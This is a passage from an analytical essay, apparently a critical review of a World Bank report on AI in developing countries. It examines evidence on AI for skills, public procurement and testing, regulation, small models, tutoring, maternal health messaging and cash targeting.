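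Skilled emigrants can help a country build skills faster by teaching remotely, mentoring start-ups, investing or coming home. The World Bank credits links with Indians abroad for part of the growth of India's software industry. There is less evidence on bringing people back. In *Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives*, Ximena Del Carpio and colleagues (2016) studied Malaysia's tax breaks for returning professionals. Approval for the scheme made applicants about 40 percent more likely to return if they already had a job offer in Malaysia, but had no clear effect on those without one. A poor country with few AI jobs to offer will probably get more from part-time arrangements, such as an engineer in Toronto supervising students in Accra by video.

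### Can AI supply the missing skills?

A serious argument for spending less on training is that AI can fill the gap. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant suggested replies to the agents, in effect passing on the habits of the best among them. With its help, agents resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average, and novices and the least skilled resolved 34 percent more.

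Something similar may be happening among new businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined records of more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found that business formation rose substantially after ChatGPT's launch. Small firms and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase, and in areas with more AI activity, founders had less experience and smaller management teams than before. But the rise was concentrated in places that already had strong AI-related skills, and registering a company is much easier than keeping it in business.

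AI helped the weakest support agents but hurt the weakest Kenyan business owners. Otis and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A support agent has one narrow task and can use most of the replies AI suggests, whereas a business owner can ask about anything and has to pick a few good ideas from a long list. AI is therefore a better substitute for skill when the tool does one job and experts have checked its advice in advance. A ministry with many inexperienced health workers would do well to give them that kind of tool, and to be more cautious about an all-purpose adviser.

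Relying on AI can also stop people from acquiring skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower than them after the researchers took it away. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided this harm. Tests of Rori, a maths tutor, in Ghana also suggest that design matters.

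The World Bank reports a larger but less certain result from China. David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu (2026) followed pupils in grades 7 to 12 in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. In the six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent. Those who kept spending as long on homework lost less. Pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already struggling. The penalty was also smaller for later users, and early users partly recovered, which suggests that families and teachers adjusted. (The Bank dates those early users to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the date may be a slip.)

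In a school with no textbooks and an absent teacher, a pupil who copies an answer from a chatbot may lose very little instruction. Copying is a greater danger in schools where homework currently makes pupils think, and teachers there can respond by having pupils do more written work in class.

### Testing what people learned

Most success stories about skills training are counts of people trained or employed. The World Bank repeats Microsoft's figure that more than 78,000 vocational learners in Kenya have achieved "AI fluency" through bootcamps, and reports that ALX, a training company, has helped 85 percent of its South African graduates find work. Neither figure measures the effect of the training itself.

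Suppose 1,000 people start a course, 600 finish it, and 85 percent of those who finish find jobs. That is 510 people, or 51 percent of those who started. If 45 percent of similar people find work without the course, it has raised employment by 6 percentage points. A government can estimate the employment rate without the course by choosing among applicants by lottery when there are too many for the places available, then tracking those who aren't selected.

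Written coursework has also become a poor test of skills. Kobbina Awuah, Urša Krenk and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) studied applications for a teaching fellowship in Ghana submitted a few months after ChatGPT's release. Detection software, which makes mistakes, flagged at least one essay from 60 percent of applicants as AI-written. Examiners should therefore watch people do the work. For example, a child can read an unfamiliar passage aloud and answer questions about it, and a technician can repair a broken system, using AI if the job allows it.

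For people who will use AI at work, the most useful thing to test is whether they can tell good answers from bad. An examiner could give a teacher 20 chatbot answers, five of them wrong, and calculate:

score = share of wrong answers rejected − share of right answers rejected

A teacher who accepts or rejects every answer scores zero. One who rejects four of the five wrong answers and three of the 15 right ones scores 80 − 20 = 60. Repeating the test three months later, with new answers, would show whether the habit lasted.

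Records of how often people use a tool are easy to collect but can mislead. In Kenya, the weaker owners consulted the adviser about as often as the stronger ones, but their businesses did worse. A trainer who looked only at the message logs would have counted both groups as a success. Evaluators also need to measure what the training was supposed to improve, such as sales, patients' health or pupils' reading.

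## Building public institutions that can buy, test and regulate AI

A ministry with well-trained staff can still sign a contract it cannot get out of, or use a tool that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. The World Bank groups such problems under "institutional quality". That term is too broad for an official to act on, so this section divides it into five tasks.

| Task | What it takes | A sign of trouble |
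|---|---|---|
| Keep usable records | Digital entries that every office fills in the same way | Clerks keep a paper register too, because they trust it more |
| Choose and buy a tool | A defined problem and a contract the ministry can leave | A free pilot became the permanent system before anyone held a tender |
| Test it | Local cases with known answers, and a pass mark set in advance | The only accuracy figure comes from the vendor |
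| Run it | A permanent team and a yearly budget | Nobody knows which version of the model is in use |
| Act when it harms people | An official who can reverse a decision, and a regulator who can stop a system | People lose a benefit without learning that software was involved |

The tasks depend on one another. A ministry cannot test a tool without records of what happened in past cases, and testing achieves little if the contract requires the ministry to keep a tool that fails.

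### Keeping records that software can use

Predictive AI learns from past cases and their outcomes, so it needs machine-readable records of both. Many governments still keep this information on paper or in scanned images.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court hears certain appeals only if they raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the two parties, a requirement called "general repercussion". Staff had to read scanned filings to find out whether an appeal met it. The court's AI system, VICTOR, turns the page images into text, finds where each document begins and ends, picks out the important ones, and checks whether the appeal matches a question the court has already classified. The World Bank reports that this takes 5 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for a civil servant.

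That figure comes from a 2020 book chapter by Daniel Becker and Isabela Ferrari. It measures speed, not accuracy, and the time actually saved depends on how carefully staff check the answer. The court's staff had also been sorting appeals into categories for years, so the system could learn from their decisions. Many ministries lack this advantage. Scanning an archive makes its text readable, but a system will have little to learn from if the ministry never recorded how each case ended.

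In *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data from Diverse Historical Tables?* (2026), Verónica Bäcker-Peral and colleagues found that generative AI could digitise large tables for a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing. The share of tables with structural errors, such as misplaced columns, fell from 61.4 to 0.35 percent. Handwritten land registers in a local language may be harder, so a government should test the method on a few hundred pages before it budgets for the whole archive.

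New records matter more than old ones in the long run, and the main difficulty is that some offices keep them less carefully than others. If busy clinics skip half the fields on a form, a model trained on the forms will have the least information about the clinics under the most strain. Records can also measure the wrong thing. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, so a model trained on arrests may keep sending patrols to the same streets whatever the true crime rate. The World Bank recommends mandatory fields, automatic checks and continuous monitoring of how complete and consistent each office's entries are. It also suggests showing frontline staff how others use the data they enter, which gives them a reason to enter it properly.

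Many government uses of AI require agencies to link their records. Matching public contracts with the company register, for example, can reveal an official who buys from a relative's firm. Estonia's X-Road system lets agencies query one another's databases without merging them, and a shared identity number lets them tell when two entries concern the same person.

Linking records without a reliable identifier can do serious harm. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised food grain because a government system wrongly matched her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar exclusions. If a state checks 10 million people and wrongly matches even 1 percent of them, 100,000 could lose their subsidised food.

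### Choosing a tool and writing the contract

The World Bank advises governments to start with an operational problem and ask whether AI is the best way to solve it. Automating a badly designed process only makes it fail faster. The answer also depends on the quality of the agency's records, since a tax office often has far better records than the primary care system in the same country.

Most governments begin by using AI for internal tasks. The World Bank's economists used GPT-5 to sort 6.1 million procurement contracts and found that 88.7 percent of the AI systems were for internal functions such as forecasting, allocating resources and picking cases to audit. Four-fifths of the AI contracts came from high-income countries, but internal functions also accounted for about 90 percent of the systems in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Such systems suit places with poor connectivity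 because a small team in the capital can run them.

The contract's performance standard deserves particular care. It should state how well the tool must work on local cases and who measures this. A promise of "95 percent accuracy" is almost useless for a rare condition. If 1 percent of people have tuberculosis, software that declares everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate. The contract should therefore specify separately how many true cases the tool must catch and how many healthy people it may wrongly flag. The ministry should hold the test cases itself so that the vendor cannot tune the tool to them.

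The contract also has to let the government switch suppliers. An AI system becomes more useful as it accumulates corrections, settings and records of past questions, and a government that cannot take these with it has to start again with the next supplier. The World Bank recommends that contracts give the government ownership of this material in a portable format, require interfaces that work with other suppliers' models, ban exclusivity and limit price rises. It warns that free pilots and donor-funded packages can tie a ministry to a supplier before any tender, so the same terms should apply to them.

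Payment by results can help, but vendors will aim at whatever the contract rewards. A vendor paid for every suspected case will flag more people, while one paid for every confirmed case will prefer clinics where the disease is common and neglect remote villages. It is safer to pay a basic fee for keeping the service running, plus a bonus for meeting the standard on the ministry's own test cases. The test has to be large enough that luck doesn't decide the bonus, because a tool that catches 90 percent of cases overall will usually score between 84 and 96 percent on a sample of 100.

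Rwanda also uses staged payments, but its agencies can describe a public problem instead of a finished product. Firms compete to solve it through a series of milestones and keep the rights to what they build. This gives small local companies a chance against large foreign ones, though the World Bank reports no results from the scheme.

### Why one-off project funding fails

Governments often budget for software as they would for a bridge, with a large sum for construction and a small one for upkeep. This suits AI badly because much of the cost comes after launch. A ministry has to keep testing the tool, pay for each use, update it when rules change and replace models that the supplier retires. If the budget ends at launch, performance declines until someone commissions an expensive replacement, and by then the people who understood the system have often left with the contractor.

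A small permanent team with a yearly budget can instead improve the system gradually and hire vendors on short contracts. The World Bank cites an estimate by Jennifer Pahlka, a former US government technology official, that starting small could deliver 85 percent of what most government systems need to do for 10 percent of the usual cost. Her estimate is based on professional experience rather than measured results.

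In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined nearly 1,500 IT projects, mostly in American public agencies, and found that one in six went over budget by an average of about 200 percent. The World Bank attributes these overruns to systems too complex for the agencies running them, but the one-in-six figure covers the whole sample, not only projects that were too complex for their agencies.

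Donors contribute to the problem when they fund a launch and leave after three years. Before accepting such a grant, a ministry should ask who will pay in the fourth year, and a lender could require an answer as a condition of the loan.

### Training the civil service

A government that buys AI needs a few staff who can turn a department's problem into requirements, judge a vendor's claims and understand how the data, model and user interface fit together, even if none of them can build AI. The World Bank stresses that these staff need authority over purchases as well as technical skill. Civil service pay scales and slow recruitment make them hard to hire, so some governments have set up digital agencies with their own employment rules.

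Other officials need to know when they may use AI and how to check its output, and many already use it without guidance. In a UNESCO survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44 percent had used AI at work but only 9 percent had received guidance. In the World Bank's government survey, none of the low-income governments gave civil servants official access to generative AI, and only 17 percent of low- and lower-middle-income governments had issued formal rules for it. Officials without an approved tool may well enter private data, such as a citizen's tax file, into a free chatbot.

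The World Bank suggests giving AI tools to digital teams first because they can spot bad output. It cites two British trials, in which technical staff reported saving 56 minutes a day with coding assistants and civil servants in general reported saving 26 minutes with Microsoft's Copilot. It calls both randomised controlled trials, but the savings are users' own estimates, and people are bad at estimating how much time they have saved. Starting with digital teams still makes sense, because programmers can test code by running it.

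Training leaders can change what they support. In *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024), Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen randomly assigned deputy ministers in Pakistan to AI training. Both the trained deputy ministers and the untrained staff who worked under them became more supportive of using AI in policy and more willing to fund digitalisation. The experiment does not show that they chose better projects. A minister who becomes keen on AI but cannot judge a vendor's claims may spend more on tools that do not work, so courses for leaders should include some examples of failure.

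India's iGOT Karmayogi platform, where 1.3 million people have completed AI courses, links completion to annual appraisals. Completion alone does not show what officials learned, so the government could also ask them to find errors in an AI-drafted letter or a vendor's proposal.

### Testing before and after launch

More than half of the low- and lower-middle-income governments in the World Bank's survey have no way to evaluate how well their AI investments perform. About 80 percent have either no methods or only basic ones, such as counting users.

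Public institutions can't rely on published research instead of testing AI tools themselves. For a World Bank background paper, Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert (2026) searched more than 280,000 papers with help from GPT-5 and found 9,762 studies of AI in health. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline health workers with real staff and patients in a low-resource setting. Of these, 17 measured whether the tool changed patients' health or the quantity, quality or cost of care.

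Seventeen out of 9,762 is under 0.2 percent, but that figure makes the evidence look a little thinner than it is. Many of the 9,762 studies concern tools for hospital specialists, which were never candidates for the final group, and the count leaves out systems that work behind the scenes, such as software that allocates medicines. However, "low-resource" includes poor areas of rich countries, so developing countries may have fewer than 17 studies to draw on. Either way, a health minister choosing a tool for village clinics will rarely find a good trial of it in a similar country.

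The World Bank recommends evaluating an AI tool in four steps: define what it should achieve, check its accuracy on local data, see whether people use it properly, and measure whether it improves lives. A tool can pass one step and fail the next. In a Kenyan trial, an AI assistant improved clinicians' record-keeping and adherence to guidelines but did not significantly improve patients' health.

India's Cough Against TB illustrates the accuracy step. A health worker uses this phone app, from the non-profit Wadhwani AI, to record a person's cough and enter symptoms, and the app estimates whether the person may have tuberculosis of the lungs. Anyone it flags needs a confirmatory test. For such screening tools, the World Health Organization has used a minimum benchmark of 90 percent sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and 70 percent specificity (the share of healthy people correctly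 cleared).

Suppose an app exactly meets this benchmark and health workers use it on 1,000 people, of whom 1 percent have the disease:

cases found = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 990 × (1 − 0.70) = 297

The app flags 306 people, and only about 3 percent of them are ill. How well this works depends heavily on how common the disease is. The last column of the table assumes that each confirmatory test costs $8 and is always right.

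| Share with tuberculosis | Cases among 1,000 people | Cases found | False alarms | Tests per case found | Test cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | 2.7 | 299 | 112 | $894 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 297 | 34 | $272 |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 285 | 7 | $59 |

The top row is close to the rate that India's national survey found among people aged 15 and over. The same app costs about one-fifteenth as much per case in a group with a 5 percent rate, such as people who live with a patient, as in the general population. The app can still be worthwhile at a 1 percent rate. Testing all 1,000 people directly would cost $800 per case, so the app would cut the cost per case by two-thirds, though it would miss one patient in ten. But a district that can process only 50 tests a week would need six weeks to test the 306 people flagged, and some of the nine patients among them would have to wait.

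AI health tools should be compared with what health workers would do without them. India's health ministry credits the app with a 12 to 16 percent rise in detected cases. To judge this claim, another country would need to know how many healthy people went for tests and how many cases were found in similar districts without the app. Two assessments of a different tool, which reads chest X-rays, had opposite results because they compared it with different alternatives. In Maharashtra, it was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists at clinics. At lung health camps in Nigeria, where the alternative was asking people about their symptoms, it found only eight more cases and raised the cost of screening significantly.

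Local testing is expensive when a disease is rare. If 1 percent of people have the disease, a ministry would have to test 10,000 people in a laboratory to find 100 patients for checking the app's sensitivity. Recruiting patients at tuberculosis clinics is much cheaper, but those patients are often sicker and cough more than people in a village, so the app will probably look better than it is. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of one good test set, as long as their patients and recording conditions are similar.

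### A Kenyan success and a Bangladeshi failure

Kenya's courts send some disputes to mediators to reduce a backlog. Court officers used to look for a mediator by phone and spreadsheet, which could take 10 days. The judiciary first introduced a digital case system, Cadaster, and its data showed that manual assignment was causing bottlenecks. It then worked with researchers on an algorithm that suggests a mediator based on accreditation, availability and the results of past cases. Shafkat Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *SMaRT*. The algorithm balances the chance of a settlement against each mediator's workload. It learns about new mediators from their results, without making assumptions based on personal characteristics. An officer makes the final choice.

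The system now assigns more than 10,000 cases a year among more than 1,500 mediators, most of them within a day. The World Bank forecasts that it will raise the case resolution rate by up to 8 percent. So far the gains have been in speed and a more even workload, and some of the gain in speed may come simply from having digital records.

In Bangladesh, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to give cash to the poorest 21 percent of 106,000 households. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Emily Aiken and colleagues compared ways of finding them. The researchers visited 5,000 households and measured their consumption to identify reliably which were poor. They then trained a model to predict consumption from more than 1,500 features of phone use, and compared it with the usual method, a survey of what each household owns. The table applies their results to 1,000 households,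 210 of them poor, and a budget for 210 payments.

| Method | Poor households that receive cash | Poor households missed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of possessions | 109 | 101 |
| Phone records | 67 | 143 |
| Lottery | 44 | 166 |

The phone model was better than chance but much worse than the survey. Phone use had only a weak link with poverty, and 6 percent of households had no phone records that the researchers could match. Fewer than half of households thought the method fair. (The World Bank writes in one place that the phone model's error rate was "about 20 percent higher". The share of poor households missed was 68 percent instead of 48, which is 20 percentage points, or about 40 percent higher.)

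The World Bank concludes that the method is not yet a solution. Aiken and colleagues are more favourable, because phone records are far cheaper to collect than surveys. Both positions are reasonable, and the right one depends on the size of the payment. The programme paid $300 per household, or $63,000 for every 1,000 households considered. If a survey visit costs $5, $58,000 is left for payments, of which about $30,000 reaches the poor. If phone records are free, using them gets about $20,000 to the poor. With payments of $30, the survey would use up most of the $6,300 budget and get less than $700 to the poor, compared with about $2,000 using phone records. Phone data may suit small, urgent payments across a whole country, while a survey suits large payments, where excluding a poor household does more harm.

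An earlier success in Togo fits this pattern. During the pandemic, the government had to pay people quickly without visiting them. The phone method missed fewer poor people than choosing by district, reducing such errors by 4 to 21 percent in the original study. Some copies of the World Bank's text mistakenly print this range as "421 percent".

The difference between Kenya and Bangladesh came from the data and checks available to each system, not from better technology. The Kenyan algorithm used records that the courts already kept for the same purpose, an officer could reject a poor suggestion, and the result of every mediation showed how well the choice had worked. In Bangladesh, phone records were only an indirect sign of poverty, and the data did not show which families the model had missed. The researchers could measure the failure only because they had paid for 5,000 household visits.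 Without those visits, a ministry would have seen payments going out on time and assumed that the system worked.

### Running a system and correcting its mistakes

An AI tool can keep running but get worse as people's circumstances change, clinics buy different equipment, or suppliers update their models. The World Bank recommends tracking simple figures, such as the share of patients or firms the tool flags, and investigating any sudden change. Staff should also review a random sample of decisions, including those about people the tool did not flag. If a tax office audits only the firms its software selects, it will find the false alarms but not the cheats the software missed.

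The people affected by an AI system will notice some errors at once that even careful monitoring misses, so they need a quick way to complain. Between 2015 and 2019, a system that the Dutch tax authority used to detect benefit fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, many of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt, and in 2021 the government resigned. It took years to stop the harm, even though the Netherlands has strong courts, a free press and an active parliament.

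A poorer country can reduce the danger by limiting what software may do alone. It can let a system flag a case but require an official to check it before payments stop. It can also continue the payments during an appeal. The notice sent to the recipient should explain the reason in plain language and name an office that can reverse the decision. Agencies also need to settle in advance who is responsible for mistakes, because the vendor, the ministry and the local official can each blame the others. These safeguards cost money, but most need no AI expertise.

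### Regulating with a small budget

The World Bank recommends starting with voluntary standards, which are technical rules that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish, for example on how to manage risk or assess a system's likely effects. It then advises governments to find out how existing laws apply to AI, clarify or extend them where necessary, and write new laws only for harms that existing ones do not cover. The Bank considers it too early to recommend a single law for all AI, because there is little evidence on how such laws perform. The European Union has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

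Governments can do a good deal to regulate AI with existing laws. In 2023, Senegal's data protection authority rejected a company's plan to monitor employees with facial recognition, and Kenya's suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises. Kenya didn't need an AI law to do this, and neither did the Philippines when it used its cybercrime law in January 2026 to block xAI's chatbot Grok over sexual images made without consent. The Philippines lifted the ban five days later, after the company added safeguards.

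But regulators need money and staff to use such powers. In a World Bank survey, 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Regulators have an interest in saying their budgets are too small, and the low-income group is small, but their enforcement record supports them. Across all income groups, the 53 economies in the Bank's assessment did worse on enforcing data protection rules than on writing them. Large companies can also resist fines. Italy fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and had still not collected the money years later. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the company said it might leave the country.

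A strong objection to starting with voluntary standards is that they favour vendors. Companies have the staff and time to help write them, while only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. Compliance can also protect a company legally, as in Texas, where following a federal risk-management framework can serve as a defence under the state's AI law. Many standards cover how a company manages risk, not how well its product works, so a certified vendor can still sell a tool that fails in local clinics.

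The World Bank warns of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt standards only on paper, and says governments should make critical standards binding where rights or safety are at stake. But if a country's regulator has ten staff and no budget for inspections, a binding rule may have as little effect as a voluntary one.

Procurement is a partial solution. A ministry can write a standard into a vendor's contract and enforce it by withholding payment. This works for systems the government buys, including many that decide on benefits, taxes and policing. It doesn't cover private lenders or employers that use AI unfairly, so a regulator with little money should probably concentrate on them. Neighbouring countries can also investigate large companies together, which makes it more costly for a company to carry out a threat to leave.

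Preserving trust is one reason to act early. The World Bank's launch statement, which Asharq Al-Awsat quoted, warned that if AI builds bias into government decisions or erodes privacy, trust "will be difficult to recover". This is plausible, and the Dutch case fits it. But to support its argument that a disaster could slow adoption for a long time, the Bank cites a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) of how fast society should adopt a risky technology while learning about its dangers. The model does not measure how trust changes after a failure. The direct harm to people such as the widow who lost her grain is a stronger reason for safeguards.

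### Whether a national AI strategy shows readiness

More than 80 countries have a national AI strategy, but Rwanda is the only one of the 25 low-income countries that does. About 10 percent of low-income countries have a dedicated AI agency, compared with 39 percent of high-income countries.

These figures do not show that poor countries would benefit from hurrying to write AI strategies, because richer countries also have more officials, better records and larger budgets. Regulators can also act without a national strategy, as Kenya's did when it suspended Worldcoin in 2023, before the country published its AI strategy in 2025.

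South Africa's government published a draft AI policy for comment in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month, after journalists found that its reference list included academic articles that do not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The officials drafting rules for AI had apparently skipped a basic step in using it. Public consultation still worked, because outsiders found the mistake before the policy took effect and the minister withdrew the draft instead of defending it.

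A strategy can still help by settling which ministry is in charge, stopping five agencies from buying the same system and showing lenders what the government wants. It is better evidence of readiness if it has a budget, deadlines and a named official responsible for each task. But a lender could learn more by asking a ministry for its latest AI contract, the results of the test it ran before launch and the file on the last decision it reversed because the software was wrong.

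## Using AI before the gaps are closed

Power lines, networks, schools and ministries take years to improve, but a nurse or farmer may want help now. The World Bank's launch statement and Gill's foreword seem to differ on whether AI can provide it. The statement puts these basics first, while Gill expects narrow AI tools to help even where power and internet are poor.

Taken literally, the launch statement means that no AI tool is useful at a site without good power and internet. A few tools that work at such sites would disprove that, but not the milder claim that AI will not spread widely without the basics. Gill's claim could mean, modestly, that AI can cope with an unreliable supply or, more ambitiously, that it can help people who have no phone, cannot read and live a day's travel from a clinic. The best evidence comes from trials of particular tools, and their locations matter as well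 as their results.

### How small AI gets round a missing complement

Small AI covers two different arrangements. Some models are small enough to run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. Others are large models that run in data centres, and people reach them by text message, WhatsApp or voice call. Of the five examples the World Bank lists, only two run on the phone itself: Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease, and the cough-screening app Cough Against TB.

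A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that store what it learned in training. Size determines how much memory the model needs, and therefore where it can run.

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where it can run | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 GB | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 GB | One server | Local network |
| More than 100 billion | Over 200 GB | Data centre | Constant internet |

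These figures correspond to two bytes of memory per parameter. Developers can compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, with some loss of accuracy, which would reduce the memory needed for a model with 3.8 billion parameters from 7.6 GB to 1.9 GB. According to the World Bank, the smallest model to match the first ChatGPT had 3.8 billion parameters in 2024, down from 540 billion in 2022. This comparison is based on an English multiple-choice test, so it gives little indication of how well such a model answers a question in Hausa.

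Gill writes that small models can run offline "on just about any hardware". This is an overstatement for small chatbots, because the cheapest smartphones often have only 2 to 4 GB of memory and need much of it for other things. The claim is far more accurate for single-task models. One that only recognises leaf diseases might have 5 million parameters, which take up 20 megabytes even at four bytes each. Narrow models are also easier to test and can outperform much larger ones at their own task. The World Bank cites a small model that detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a far larger one.

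The assistant for Sierra Leonean teachers uses the other arrangement. As *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* explains, it appears as a contact in WhatsApp. When a teacher writes to it, a program forwards the conversation to OpenAI's model with standing instructions, such as to use short, simple language and assume a classroom with few resources. The program sends back the model's answer. The teacher needs only a phone that runs WhatsApp and enough signal for a short message. Ask Viamo Anything, another of the Bank's examples, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so its users don't need a smartphone, mobile data or the ability to read.

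An AI model that runs on a phone keeps working when the mobile mast loses power, but its knowledge goes out of date unless someone updates it. It can also be far less capable than a model in a data centre, which needs a connection and costs money every time someone asks it a question.

### Tutoring and health advice by message

Pupils use Rori, a maths tutor, through WhatsApp, which requires mobile data, although Gill's foreword describes it as "delivered by text message". Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested it in Ghana between February and August 2023 and reported the results in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024). They randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to carry on as usual. Pupils in the five schools borrowed phones for two half-hour sessions a week and worked through short lessons, with a hint after a wrong answer and then a worked solution. They improved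 by 5.13 questions on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the other pupils, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The tutoring cost about $5 per pupil a year.

The World Bank calls this nearly a full year of learning. The figure is high partly because the other pupils gained so little from seven months of ordinary lessons.

The result is also less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools but analysed the 477 pupils as if they had assigned each one separately. Pupils in the same school share teachers and tend to do similarly well, so they provide less information than 477 unrelated children would. The usual correction multiplies the margin of error by

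√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of pupils per school, here about 43, and ρ measures how alike they are. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), the plan for a follow-up study, gives a ρ of 0.09 based on this trial. If that figure holds for schools and for improvement in scores, the margin of error is 2.2 times as large. With only 11 schools, the 95 percent interval for the extra gain then runs from about zero to six questions.

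Absences also make the result less certain. About 30 percent of the pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20 percent in the other schools, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. If they were also learning more slowly, the results overstate Rori's benefit. Rising Academies, which developed Rori, also runs the schools, and Horne-Robinson worked there.

It is not yet clear whether the gains survive in ordinary schools. According to the AEA RCT Registry, staff made frequent visits during the earlier evaluation to check that schools used Rori as planned. The follow-up, a 2025 pilot in 17 schools, was meant to find out whether government schools and other private schools could manage without this. But it could reliably detect only effects of 0.49 standard deviations or more, larger than the one in the first trial, and the registry entry lists no results.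 J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial with 45 schools and 8,100 pupils, which should be much more informative. (J-PAL is a research network that specialises in randomised trials.)

Trials of other AI tutors give reason to expect smaller gains. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, *One Click Away* found that access to Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the primary pupils given dedicated time to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it. Ghanaian pupils may have more to gain because they have fewer other sources of help, but the supervised hour could be a large part of why Rori worked.

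Rori also requires pupils to read English, which rules out many of the children furthest behind. It teaches middle-school maths, but many of its users outside classrooms may not be children. *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) reports a median age of 19 among the 141 users who gave their age.

PROMPTS, a service from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, needs less from its users because it works by ordinary text message. It sends advice and reminders timed to the stage of a woman's pregnancy and lets her ask questions. Software sorts the questions by topic and urgency, answers the routine ones and passes the rest to trained staff.

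In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities from November 2021 to August 2022. They invited women at a randomly chosen half of the facilities to enrol on the platform, and later surveyed women from both groups by phone. The differences in the table are adjusted for the women's characteristics, so they do not exactly equal the gaps between the first two columns.

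| Outcome | Comparison facilities | PROMPTS facilities | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% | +7.4 |
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% | +3.1 |
| Arrived within two hours of giving birth | 25% | 22% | −2.8 |
| Always put the baby to sleep on its back | 3% | 5% | +1.9 |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% | No clear difference |

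Across five broader areas, such as knowledge and newborn care, the gains were small, at 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, and were based on the women's own reports. Vatsa and colleagues found no clear overall effect on seeking care for danger signs, one of the service's main aims. The trial was too small to detect effects on health.

The service is cheap, though, at 74 cents per woman, or roughly $10 for each additional woman who received the recommended postnatal visits. The Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*, a funder's profile from September 2025, gives a cost of about $2.50 per mother, which would raise the $10 to $34. Kenyan counties pay only a tenth of the cost, and donors pay the rest.

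The World Bank describes PROMPTS as running on UlizaLlama, a Swahili model adapted from Meta's Llama, but the women in the trial it reports received automated replies from an older system. The trial ended in August 2022, before Meta released the first Llama model, so the results do not show how well the generative version works. They also do not separate the effect of the AI from that of the scheduled reminders, which could account for much of the benefit.

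PROMPTS has since grown to more than 15,000 questions a day across Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, a competition entry. In March 2026, eHealth Africa (2026) announced the service's launch in the Nigerian state of Kano, where it aims to reach 25,000 mothers in Hausa and English. Nurses' time may limit further growth. When the service received 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, the Rockefeller Foundation reported that 30 percent went to about a dozen nurses, or around 275 a day for each nurse if all of them worked every day.

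Evidence from this larger service is weaker than the trial's. The Mulago Foundation points out that 88 percent of PROMPTS users reported at least four antenatal visits in 2025, compared with 57 percent of women nationally. But 78 percent of the trial's comparison group also reached four visits, so who enrols probably explains much of the difference.

### Forecasts and diagnoses

Weather forecasts require even less of the user, because a weather service can do all the computing and send each farmer only the result. Gill writes that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana up to $560 each. The trial of forecasts there is good evidence that they help, but weak evidence about AI, because the forecast it tested did not come from one of the AI weather models that appeared in the 2020s. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*,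 the forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and drew on advances in weather modelling. Its method, published in 2016, uses regional temperature and humidity to detect early signs of the monsoon.

In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive the forecast, receive insurance or serve as a comparison group. The forecast group had 497 households in 100 villages, according to J-PAL. These households received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, early enough to change what they planted. Farmers who got better news than they had expected farmed more land, while those who got worse news farmed less. Because the effect depended on what each farmer had expected, multiplying $560 by the number of farmers in India would not give a reliable national total. The forecast would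 have been wrong in about 27 percent of the past 50 years, so farmers who rely on it still need some protection against a bad season.

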